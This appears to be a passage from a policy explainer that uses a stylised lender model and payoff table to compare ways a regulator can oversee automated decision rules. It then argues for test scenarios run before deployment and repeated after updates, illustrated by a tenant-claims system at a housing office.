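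They compare the options with an invented lender that can use a risky rule, which approves many borrowers, or a cautious one. The lender's data look promising three-quarters of the time, and the economy then does well with probability two-thirds. The rest of the time, the data show that a downturn is certain. The regulator wants the lender to use the risky rule when the data look promising and the cautious rule when they don't, but the lender always prefers the risky rule. An in-depth check of the lender's choice costs the regulator c.

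| What the regulator does | What the lender does | Lender's average profit | Regulator's average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always uses the risky rule | 4 | 2 |
| Bans the risky rule | Always uses the cautious rule | 2.5 | 2 |
| Severely punishes every bad outcome | Always uses the cautious rule | 2.5 | 2 |
| Checks the lender's choice before use | Follows the data | 3.75 | 2.75 − c |
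| Checks the choice only after a bad outcome | Follows the data | 3.75 | 2.75 − c/4 |

Punishing every bad outcome makes the lender too cautious, because a downturn can follow even when the data looked promising. The regulator can avoid this by checking the lender's choice and judging it on what the lender knew at the time. If the regulator checks only after a bad outcome, it checks a quarter of the time (3/4 × 1/3), and the threat of punishment keeps the lender honest. With c = 1, checking beforehand leaves the regulator with 1.75, less than doing nothing would, while checking afterwards leaves it with 2.5.

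These results depend on the numbers in the example. A milder penalty that cancelled the lender's profit after a bad outcome would also have led it to follow the data, without any in-depth check. But that penalty would stop working if the economy might still do well after a warning, because the lender could then gamble on keeping its profit. Late checks have a similar weakness when the possible punishment is small compared with the gain. For example, the maximum penalty under New York City's hiring law might not deter a large employer.

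Late checks also need a trigger. The regulator in the model always sees the bad outcome, but a tenant whom the housing office wrongly rejects may never complain, and the error would appear in the office's statistics as just another rejected claim. Routine test cases can provide the trigger. The regulator could submit a few dozen test claims every quarter and carry out a full inspection only if the system fails.

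By then, some tenants may have lost their homes. The regulator therefore has good reason to require the office to run a set of test scenarios before the system decides its first real claim, even if the expensive inspection comes later. A pass would apply only to the version the office tested, so the regulator would have to repeat the test after each substantial update.
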